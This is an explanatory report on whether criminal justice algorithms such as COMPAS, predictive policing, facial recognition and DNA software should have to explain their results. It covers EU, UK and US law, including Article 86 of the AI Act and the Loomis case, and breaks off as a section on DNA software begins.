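# Mandatory explanation of AI in criminal justice: the case for and against

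## What does it mean to require a criminal justice algorithm to explain its results?

An explanation mandate is a legal rule that lets a public body use an algorithm only if it can explain the algorithm's results to someone, such as the defendant, the judge or a regulator. In criminal justice, the rule would bind police forces, courts, prisons and probation services, which use software to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, decide where to send patrols, identify faces and interpret DNA.

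The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) reported that the AI used in criminal justice consisted mainly of conventional statistics such as regression, which fits a weighted formula to past cases, although agencies were starting to adopt image recognition and generative systems. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a survey of American uses by the research organisation RAND, found little comprehensive data on adoption and concluded that agencies had taken up these tools faster than anyone had agreed on standards for evaluating them.

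### The systems and what they lead to

Risk assessment tools score how likely a person is to reoffend, miss a court date or commit violence. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the American company Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998. It uses 137 questions about topics including criminal record, friends, work, housing and attitudes. The official who receives the result sees a bar chart. Northpointe's sample report, *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, has bars from 1 to 10 for violence, recidivism and failure to appear in court, then bars for criminal history and personal needs.

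A COMPAS score is a rank, not a probability. Northpointe sorted a reference group of offenders by raw score and divided the list into ten parts of roughly equal size, so a person with an 8 falls in the eighth part from the bottom. In its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the company treats 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. It also warns that a score has meaning only relative to the reference group, which the agency selects. If that group were very violent, a low score would not necessarily mean a low risk.

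The guide also gives the outline of the formula for violent reoffending, which has five inputs:

risk = −w₁(age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(work and education problems) + w₅(history of non-compliance)

Each w is a weight. The company does not print the values, but it gives a hypothetical case that shows how much age matters. A man of 51, first arrested at 33, has five past arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences, which put him in the top tenth for history of violence. His risk score is 3. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, his score would be 8.

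Agencies use COMPAS scores for different decisions. In Michigan, probation staff put the results into the presentence report, which the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer read before sentencing. The Michigan Department of Corrections, in *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), describes a pilot in which two judges wrote that the information had not changed their sentences but had helped them match probation conditions to the person. The department uses another version of the tool in parole decisions. In Wisconsin, COMPAS informs decisions from arrest to final discharge, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* page. A jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses it to set custody levels, which determine where people are housed. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention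 Center*, found that staff there overrode its recommendation in about 4.8% of cases.

England and Wales have used their own system, OASys, since 2001. *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, includes complaints from prisoners that they could not challenge false information stored in OASys. The government planned to replace the system in 2026.

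Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur or who may be involved in it. The Los Angeles Police Department used a program that forecast locations until 2020, when its chief said that it was not worth the cost and that nobody could show it worked. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024), a law review article by a lawyer and a computer scientist, discusses this program and the two cases below. Police commanders use such forecasts to decide where to send patrols. If officers record more offences in an area because they are there to see them, the new records can push the area's next forecast higher. Prosecutors do not offer these forecasts as evidence, so courts have not reviewed them.

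Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. In *People v. Reyes*, a New York case from 2020, a security camera filmed someone stealing packages from a mailroom. A police unit ran an image from the video through the software and got one "possible match", a mugshot. A detective compared the mugshot with a still from the video and decided that the defendant was the thief. The prosecution never sought to present the software's comparison to a jury. An output like this can start a case without being used at trial, so a rule that grants explanations only for trial evidence would not cover it.

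Courts hear evidence from DNA-mixture software, which estimates whether a suspect could be one of several people whose DNA is in a sample. New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and kept the code private until a federal judge ordered its disclosure in 2016. Concerns about the program's accuracy then emerged, and the city stopped using it. In 2019 a New York trial judge ruled that relying on its results had been an error. The judge noted that for samples that actually contained DNA from four or more people, estimates of the chance of an incorrect conclusion exceeded 50%.

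### Secrecy and complexity

Writers often call these systems black boxes, a term with two meanings that people tend to confuse. A model may be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex for anyone to follow, or for both reasons.

The COMPAS violence scale is a clear example of an algorithm that is opaque because it is secret. Severson notes that its developer has published which variables enter each risk scale but keeps the weights proprietary. Given the five inputs and their weights, anyone who can multiply and add could work out a score by hand. Publishing the weights and the rules for scoring the inputs would remove most of the opacity.

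Many facial recognition programs are hard to explain even when their workings are disclosed, because they use neural networks, which pass an image through a long chain of calculations and pick out features that have no easy description in words. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court required the prosecution to give the defence information on the design, specifications and operation of the software used, and on the database searched. An expert can use such material to test how often the program errs, among other things, but nobody can read a neural network's code and see why the program returned a particular mugshot as the match. To find that out, the agency needs either a separate method of explanation or a different kind of model.

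Garrett and Rudin call a model transparent if its formula is available and interpretable if a person can understand the formula. A model can be either one without the other. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, by a group of computer scientists in Communications of the ACM, argues that publishing source code is in general neither sufficient nor necessary. It calls for a clear description of how the system gets from data to output, and the chance to test the system independently. Publishing code can still be useful, though. Disclosure of the New York DNA program's code did not make its statistics simple, but it let outsiders find faults that had stayed hidden.

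Many risk tools are not black boxes in either sense. Garrett and Rudin report that government agencies develop most of them and that the large majority set out how each factor is scored. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, has nine factors and fits on a short worksheet. A mandate would therefore require little of many existing risk tools. It would mainly affect commercial products and software that analyses faces or DNA.

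### A worked example

Suppose a court uses a points table to decide who is "high risk". Being under 25 adds 2 points, each prior arrest adds 1 point, up to 3, and a missed court date adds 2. Anyone with 4 points or more gets the label. A 23-year-old woman comes before the court with two arrests on record and no missed dates. One of those arrests is somebody else's, which a clerk entered under her name by mistake.

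| | Record with the error | Corrected record |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Prior arrests | 2 | 1 |
| Missed court date | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |
| Label | High risk | Not high risk |

With the table and her record, she can find the wrong entry and show that it decided the outcome. Her lawyer doesn't need an expert for this. She can also object to the rule itself, for instance by asking why being 23 should count as much as two arrests.

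Now suppose the same label came from a model that nobody can follow. If she can see her record, she can still spot the false arrest, but she cannot tell whether it affected the label. The model may have given arrests almost no weight, or it may have relied on a proxy, an input that stands in for another fact, as a postcode may stand in for race. She cannot check the arithmetic, and she does not know which other entries in her file to review. If the court agreed, it could correct the record and run the model again, which would show whether that arrest changed the label but not what else had counted.

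If the court had used the simple table but kept it secret, she would have the same problem. The court could then solve it by giving her a copy of the table.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The points table is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow from input to result. Simplicity is a matter of degree here. A decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, is normally easy to read, but Porębski (2024), in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, points out that one with 10,000 branching points and endpoints would defeat almost anybody, experts included. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

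When people cannot follow a model, engineers can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its result. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to that result. The woman in the example might receive a sheet naming her age and her arrests as the main factors. The sheet would come from a second calculation about the model's result and would not show the model's own working. Porębski warns that such explanations usually leave out part of the basis for a result and can be unstable, though good, validated ones give at least an approximate picture.

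An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model used and how. It is plausible if the reader finds it convincing. If the model had relied on the woman's postcode, a sheet about age and arrests would be unfaithful but still plausible, because most people expect to see those factors. A reader could not tell from the sheet alone that it was wrong.

A faithful explanation can also seem wrong. COMPAS leaves the current offence out of its violence scale because Northpointe found that it did not help to predict general violent reoffending. Someone charged with a violent crime can therefore score low, and the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* has a section on such "counter-intuitive" results. Many readers would think a faithful explanation of that score was a mistake, so asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them is a poor test of whether it is true.

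### Three forms of mandate

Lawmakers who want explanations can ask for different things. The most modest rule requires disclosure of the system's formula or code, its data and the results of any tests. Warren and colleagues recommend something close to this for decisions that affect liberty. Courts would state in their findings that they used AI, and defence lawyers would get full access to the tool and its reasoning. Disclosure deals with secrecy, but it may not help a defendant understand the result. The 23-year-old woman would get everything she needs from the points table, but she could not read the file for a neural network.

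A second kind of rule would require an explanation for each result. Agencies could keep using complex models, but every person scored would receive an explanation of their own result. If nobody can follow the model, that explanation has to be post hoc, and the rule's value depends on whether it accurately reflects how the model reached the result.

The strictest rule would permit only interpretable models. Garrett and Rudin argue for a version of this rule, with a presumption in favour of interpretable models that the government could overcome only with strong evidence. Researchers disagree about whether such models are less accurate, and the answer may depend on whether the data are criminal records or photographs.

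Porębski sorts the regulatory options by complexity alone: accept models with no explanation, require at least a post-hoc explanation, or insist on models that are readable without a separate explanation. The scale leaves out disclosure, because an agency can publish every line of a model that nobody understands. Porębski rules out the first option for all courts and wants the third for criminal law, arguing that an approximate explanation leaves doubt about the result. Because criminal courts resolve doubt in favour of the accused, a tool that nobody can fully read could undermine the decisions it was meant to support.

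### Who the explanation is for

Metikoš (2024) argues in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems* that what counts as an explanation depends on who receives it and what they need it for. For people in court, Metikoš defines an explanation as information that helps them understand how a system reached an output so that they can better contest it. Contesting a decision means trying to have it corrected or reversed, which calls for an account of that one result. A general description of how the system works may be of little use. Computer scientists writing in *Communications of the ACM* say a defendant should be told which data the system used, where the data came from, and the logic that led from the data to the recommendation.

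A judge or police officer instead has to decide how much weight to give the output. The same computer scientists cite research in which mock jurors greatly overestimated the probability behind labels such as "high risk". The scientists want tools to state how much risk there is, and of what. Officials also need to know what a score leaves out. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the software cannot take into account. The violence score does not include the current offence, so an officer who assumes it does may miss a case that calls for an override.

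A regulator needs a tool's error rates by group and by place, because bias shows up across many cases and a tool that treats racial groups alike in one city may not do so in another. An explanation of one person's score is of little use for this. California requires an audit of pretrial risk tools every three years. The public's first question is whether the state should use the tool at all, and to answer that, people may want to know why the designers chose its factors and weights. If a law requires "an explanation" without saying who it is for, the agency can write one for whichever reader is easiest to satisfy.

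### The dispute

Supporters of a mandate start from cases like that of the 23-year-old woman. They argue that the state should not hold someone because of a result that person cannot examine. Courts have not reliably prevented this. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although the defence could not see how the company had calculated it. Sceptics may object to this secrecy too, but they worry that an agency can satisfy the law with explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Such an explanation could leave a defendant worse off than none, because it gives the judge convincing reasons to accept a wrong score. Sceptics can add that some of the best-known evidence against COMPAS did not require explanations of individual scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed racial disparities in the tool's errors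 by comparing scores with what people later did. Much of the disagreement is therefore about factual questions: whether anyone can check that an explanation is faithful, what judges and defendants do with the explanations they get, and whether readable models or independent testing would protect people better.

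## What does European law already require?

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, already gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that public bodies and companies make with the help of AI. It is doubtful whether a suspect can use that right against the police today. Legislators postponed most of the surrounding rules in July 2026, and the data protection law that governs the police gives suspects weaker rights than other people have.

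The Act splits its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Suppose a police force, as deployer, wants software that scores people already known to police on how likely they are to commit a burglary in the next year, so that officers can choose whom to watch. The Tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing (2026), a Dutch parliamentary committee on fundamental rights, noted that similar AI systems already in use predict reoffending by young sex offenders.

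### The AI Act applied to a police profiling tool

The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, exclude systems that only carry out rules people wrote. A points table that a committee drew up by hand may therefore fall outside the Act, while a model that learned its weights from past cases would normally fall within it.

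Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned AI that assesses or predicts the risk of a person committing a crime solely on the basis of profiling, or of the person's personality traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A detective may therefore use software to help assess a man whose fingerprints were on a burgled house's broken window, but not software that picks him out only from his age, address and debts. The ban covers predictions about people, so it doesn't apply to forecasts of where burglaries will happen.

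The burglary tool lies between these cases, and its legality depends on the word "solely". The tool uses past convictions, which are facts about crimes but not about the burglary it predicts. A force could also argue that its officers add their own judgement to every score, so no decision rests on profiling alone. If a court accepted an officer's brief look at the score as enough, the ban would prohibit very little. The Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the list of bans in May 2026 and concluded that it was too early to judge how they were working, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

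A tool that the ban doesn't cover will almost certainly be "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that are legal but need safeguards. The high-risk law enforcement uses listed in Annex III include tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling, tools that assess past criminal behaviour, and tools that profile people during an investigation. The Act counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement authorities, so these entries also cover prison and probation services. Annex III also lists facial recognition that searches a database for a match, and systems that help judges interpret facts and law.

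Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list from the high-risk label if they do not materially influence decisions. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so the burglary tool counts as high-risk.

Two duties for high-risk systems concern explanation. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. For facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match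 before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police where this requirement would be disproportionate.

Both duties serve the police officer. The person with the high score gets nothing from them directly, and has to rely on Article 86.

### What Article 86 gives the person

Under Article 86, a person may ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which gives the text as it stood after the July 2026 changes, this right applies only if the deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output and the system is on the Annex III list, in any category except critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way that the person considers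 harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

An arrest or a refusal of parole would meet the last condition. A decision to watch someone might not, and the person may never learn of it.

How much the AI must have contributed to a decision is also open to argument. The matching recital refers to decisions based mainly on the AI's output, which would exclude a score that an officer treated as one factor among many. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue for reading the article more broadly, to cover any use of a kind that can substantially influence the outcome. They reason that legislators would not have passed an article that added nothing to existing data protection law. On their reading, the police could not avoid the duty to explain simply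 by having an officer sign off each score.

Even then, the explanation may reveal little. The force might write to a man it has placed under supervision: "Software ranked you in the highest group. An officer reviewed the ranking and your two recent convictions, and approved supervision." This letter describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not which inputs produced the ranking, so the man could not tell whether an error in his file had affected it. He could argue that this is inadequate, because the recital also calls for an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC (2026), the European consumer federation, similarly argues that the information must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. The force would answer that the article requires an account of the decision and does not mention how the model works internally.

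The right does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, restricts the duty to explain. It also applies only so far as EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already contains an equivalent right. That is a fair point about banks and employers, but the GDPR does not cover police work. Article 86 could therefore add more in criminal justice than anywhere else, provided that national exceptions do not remove it entirely.

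### When the rules apply

The EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The dates for the burglary tool are now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling |
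| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 on the wording of the timetable |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including Articles 13 and 14 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' existing high-risk systems |

Article 86 applies from a different date than the high-risk rules because it is in a different chapter. The Omnibus postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain the high-risk classification and the duties of providers and deployers, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. Wendehorst and Dorffner write that the European Parliament added it late in the negotiations, and that neither the Commission's draft nor the member states' position had contained anything like it. They agree with other lawyers that it belonged beside Article 26, which lists the deployer's duties. If legislators had put it there, the postponement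 would have covered it.

Going by the wording of the timetable, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives that date, as does a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), though the manual predates the Omnibus. The European Commission's page on the article gives no date. The list of new dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, does not include Article 86.

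A police force that wanted to refuse a request for an explanation could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, when Article 6, the provision that makes a system high-risk, begins to apply. This argument is not very convincing, since Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III and anyone can check whether a tool is on it.

The other argument is stronger. Article 111(2) covers high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when the high-risk rules start. For their operators, a term that includes deployers, "this Regulation" applies only if the system's design later changes significantly. Only the bans in Article 5 apply regardless. The high-risk rules start in December 2027, so Article 111(2) covers every tool that police forces use today. Read literally, it means that Article 86 is in force but applies to no system until then. Public authorities' existing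 systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a force with an old tool might delay complying for nearly four years.

A suspect could reply that the clause exists to spare organisations from redesigning products they have already bought, and that answering a letter requires no redesign. That is a sensible account of its purpose, but the text exempts operators from the whole Regulation, so a court would have to read it narrowly to agree. A Bulgarian court referred questions about Article 86 to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24). That dispute concerns a telephone company's charges and began before August 2026, so it is poorly suited to settling what the police owe a suspect.

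The staggered dates have left another gap. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and for police uses it refers to the notification rules in police data protection law. Wendehorst and Dorffner stress that this duty is closely tied to Article 86, because people cannot ask about a system they have never heard of. But the duty is in Chapter III, so it does not apply until December 2027.

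Someone who gets no answer can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office more power over some systems, but left national authorities to supervise the ones used by law enforcement authorities and courts. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that the right to complain counts as a remedy. Several countries were also late in setting up supervisors. When the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline in summer 2026, only a small group of member states had notified the Commission of their main contact point.

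### Why the legislators delayed

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national governments. A harmonised standard translates a legal duty into engineering steps, and if a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and they missed the deadlines of April 2025 and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on the quality management of organisations that provide AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, since updated by its research service. The rest, including those on transparency and human oversight, were still in development. Providers therefore have no agreed standard for what makes an output interpretable under Article 13.

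The Commission was also late. The Act required it to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but it published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July.

The Dutch committee accepted that organisations need standards, but concluded that postponing the rules also delays effective protection of fundamental rights. It pointed out that the wider exemption for existing systems gives companies a reason to sell products before the new date. The EU's data protection authorities had asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, but legislators postponed the high-risk transparency rules with the rest. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that the outcome weakens the Act and emboldens industry lobbyists. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the Act's requirements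 for high-risk systems are excessive, and that the Omnibus amendments postponed this problem without fixing it.

The case for delay is weaker for police tools than for commercial products. Even without a European standard, a police force can explain how it used a score. But it needs the provider's help to explain how the model produced the score, and the missing standards matter for that explanation.

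### Police data protection law and the GDPR

Until the AI Act takes full effect, a suspect depends mainly on EU data protection law. The GDPR covers most organisations, but the Law Enforcement Directive covers police, prosecutors, criminal courts and prisons when they handle personal data to prevent, investigate or punish crime. Each member state writes the directive into its own law.

Both laws restrict decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Article 11 of the Directive allows such a decision only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. It also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, religion or health. The Directive mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, as one of the safeguards national law should offer.

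The word "solely" causes the same problem here as in the AI Act. If an officer considers the score before acting, the police can say that Article 11 does not apply. The Court of Justice limited this argument under the GDPR in *SCHUFA* (2023), where it held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender's choice depended decisively on it. Article 11 has similar wording, so a court could treat a police score the same way if officers almost always followed it, but *SCHUFA* does not require this.

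The two laws differ most on access to information. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 14 of the Directive has no such phrase, but it entitles a suspect to learn whether the police hold data about them, what the data are, where they came from, why the police process them, who has received them and how long the police will keep them. The woman in the earlier example could use this right to find the false arrest, but not to learn how it had affected her score.

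The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check judged the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, and the agency relied on trade secrecy.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to obtain the result. The agency had to give it in a concise and intelligible form, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. The Court also ruled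 that if the agency claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule.

A suspect would benefit from every part of this ruling. The woman in the example would have learned from a counterfactual that with one fewer arrest she would not have been "high risk". But the Court was interpreting words in the GDPR that the Directive lacks, and the GDPR expressly excludes police processing. The suspect's best reply is that the recital to the Directive mentions an explanation, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy whichever law applies. Even so, it is odd that a person who loses a €10 phone contract has a clearer right to an explanation than someone the police put under surveillance.

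### What courts have decided about opaque systems

The Charter argument has some support in an earlier judgment on police use of data. *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, concerned an EU directive under which airlines hand over passenger records and police units screen them automatically for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers had found the automated match wrong for at least five out of six people identified.

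The directive required the police to screen passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It added, more generally, that because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had picked out a particular passenger. The officer reviewing the match would then have no reasons to assess, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy, especially when trying to show that the result was discriminatory.

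These remarks come close to a rule against black boxes in policing, but their legal reach is limited. The Court was interpreting one directive, and its ruling on self-learning systems depended on the word "pre-determined". That part of the reasoning would not cover a neural network that engineers train once and then freeze, because such a network does not change its own criteria, though it would be just as hard to understand. The point about remedies applies whether or not a system keeps learning, so a defendant could use it against any model that nobody can understand.

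France's Constitutional Council had reached a similar position in June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC on a new data protection law. The Council required any authority that bases an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm to have enough command of it to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm processed their case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Nor may it rely solely on an algorithm whose main principles it cannot disclose because of a protected secret. The ruling is again limited to decisions based solely on an algorithm, and it covers administrative decisions, not criminal judgments. French law goes further for courts and bans any judgment of a person's behaviour that is based on automated processing meant to evaluate their personality.

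The AI Act does not bind the police in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. Their rule on automated decisions is in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote. When the police make a decision that has a serious adverse effect on someone, without meaningful human involvement, they must give that person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The police may withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but only if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Before the 2025 Act, the police needed specific legal authority for every fully automated decision of this kind. They now need either that authority or the person's explicit consent, and only when the decision involves sensitive data such as ethnicity or biometrics.

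The British rule requires "information", which need not amount to an explanation. It also does not apply when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, so it does not cover a probation officer who weighs an OASys score before writing a report.

### Does secrecy protect investigations?

All these laws let the police withhold some information. Article 15 of the Law Enforcement Directive allows states to restrict access to data to avoid obstructing an inquiry, harming the prevention or detection of crime, or endangering public security or other people's rights. A restriction may last only as long as it is necessary and proportionate. The police may also withhold the reasons for a refusal if giving them would defeat its purpose.

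One justification for withholding an explanation is that it could tip off a suspect. If the police told a man that his score rose because of calls to a certain number, he would learn that they had his phone records and could warn the person he had called. This is a good reason for silence during a covert investigation. It is much weaker once the police have arrested and charged him, because he then knows about the investigation and the prosecution has to show the defence much of its evidence. It is also a poor reason to hide a tool's general design, because people cannot learn from the design whether the police are watching them.

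The other justification for secrecy is that people who know the criteria will game them, changing their inputs without becoming less dangerous. The usual reply is that nobody can game their age or past record, which is a good answer for many risk assessment tools. Four of the five inputs to the COMPAS violence scale concern age or past record, which a defendant cannot change after reading the formula. The fifth covers work and education, and a probation officer would advise a defendant to find a job even if it didn't lower the score. American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, whose factors are public.

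The reply does not work for every input. COMPAS also uses answers about friends and attitudes, which people can lie about. A smuggler who knew the criteria for screening air passengers could pay with another card or book a different route. The police therefore have a real reason for secrecy when people can easily fake the facts, but not when the facts come from an official record. Lawyers could also collect hundreds of individual explanations and work out criteria that no single letter disclosed. That risk matters little for a points table that is already public, but it could matter for passenger screening.

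In the air passenger case, the Court held that the authorities do not have to reveal the criteria to a passenger during the administrative procedure, but must enable the passenger to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. This protects a live investigation and still gives someone outside the police a chance to find a mistake. This safeguard depends on the judge being able to understand the program, so it works much better for a short list of criteria than for a neural network.

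### Must the explanation be faithful?

None of these texts uses the word "faithful" or sets a test for distinguishing a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful", but those words describe how a reader receives an explanation, and an inaccurate one can still be clear. A deployer that knowingly gave a false explanation would surely breach the article, but the article has no rule for a deployer that passes on, in good faith, a post-hoc explanation that does not match what the model did.

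Article 14 comes closer to requiring faithful explanations. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, and an officer who relies on an unfaithful explanation will not do so. But the article mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available" only as an aid, and doesn't require anyone to show that those tools are accurate. The standards still in development could add that requirement.

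The clearest wording comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". The explanation must therefore accurately describe the system that produced the result, not just sound plausible. The Court did not say how anyone should check this, beyond letting an authority or a judge see the disputed information. It was also interpreting a law that does not apply to the police.

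## What can a defendant in the United States find out about the algorithm?

A defendant in the United States can sometimes find out how an algorithm works, but rarely has a right to learn why it produced a particular result. No federal law resembles Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Defence lawyers have to argue from more general rules: the constitutional guarantee of due process, or fair procedure; discovery, in which the prosecution hands over material before trial; and the rules on what evidence a court may hear. A few states also have statutes about algorithms. What a defendant learns therefore depends on the state and the stage the case has reached.

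### Loomis and the secret score

The leading decision on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He denied any role in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the other three into account at sentencing.

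The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its measures: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless called them factors in determining the appropriate sentence. The judge told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. Loomis received two consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

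Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three due process grounds. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not check the score because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. They also have a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS describes groups. Finally, the software took his gender into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

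The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge. The assessment listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests, which he could check. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

This reasoning deals with false inputs, but Loomis was complaining about how the software used its inputs. Like the woman with the false arrest, he could have corrected an entry but not shown that it affected his score. The judge knew as little as he did, but that did not help him. Even how COMPAS used gender remained unclear. Loomis believed that it counted gender as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. The court upheld the use of gender without settling which of them was right.

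The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The rules on diversion and imprisonment are hard to reconcile, because a judge who diverts someone from prison has decided whether to imprison them.

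Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must now list these limits and give the judge five warnings:

- Northpointe's claim of secrecy has prevented disclosure of how the tool weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
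- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. (The court said that officials should update this warning if someone did.)
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

A judge learns from the warnings that the method is secret and that the score should be used with care, but still cannot tell whether this defendant's score is too high, too low or about right.

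Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy. Loomis never learned the weights, who was in the comparison group or how his gender affected his score. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but Loomis had no way to test that. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

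### Access to DNA software

The Wisconsin court did not have to decide whether COMPAS was reliable enough to be evidence, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Those rules apply at trial, where prosecutors use DNA software, and some defendants have learned more about the software there.

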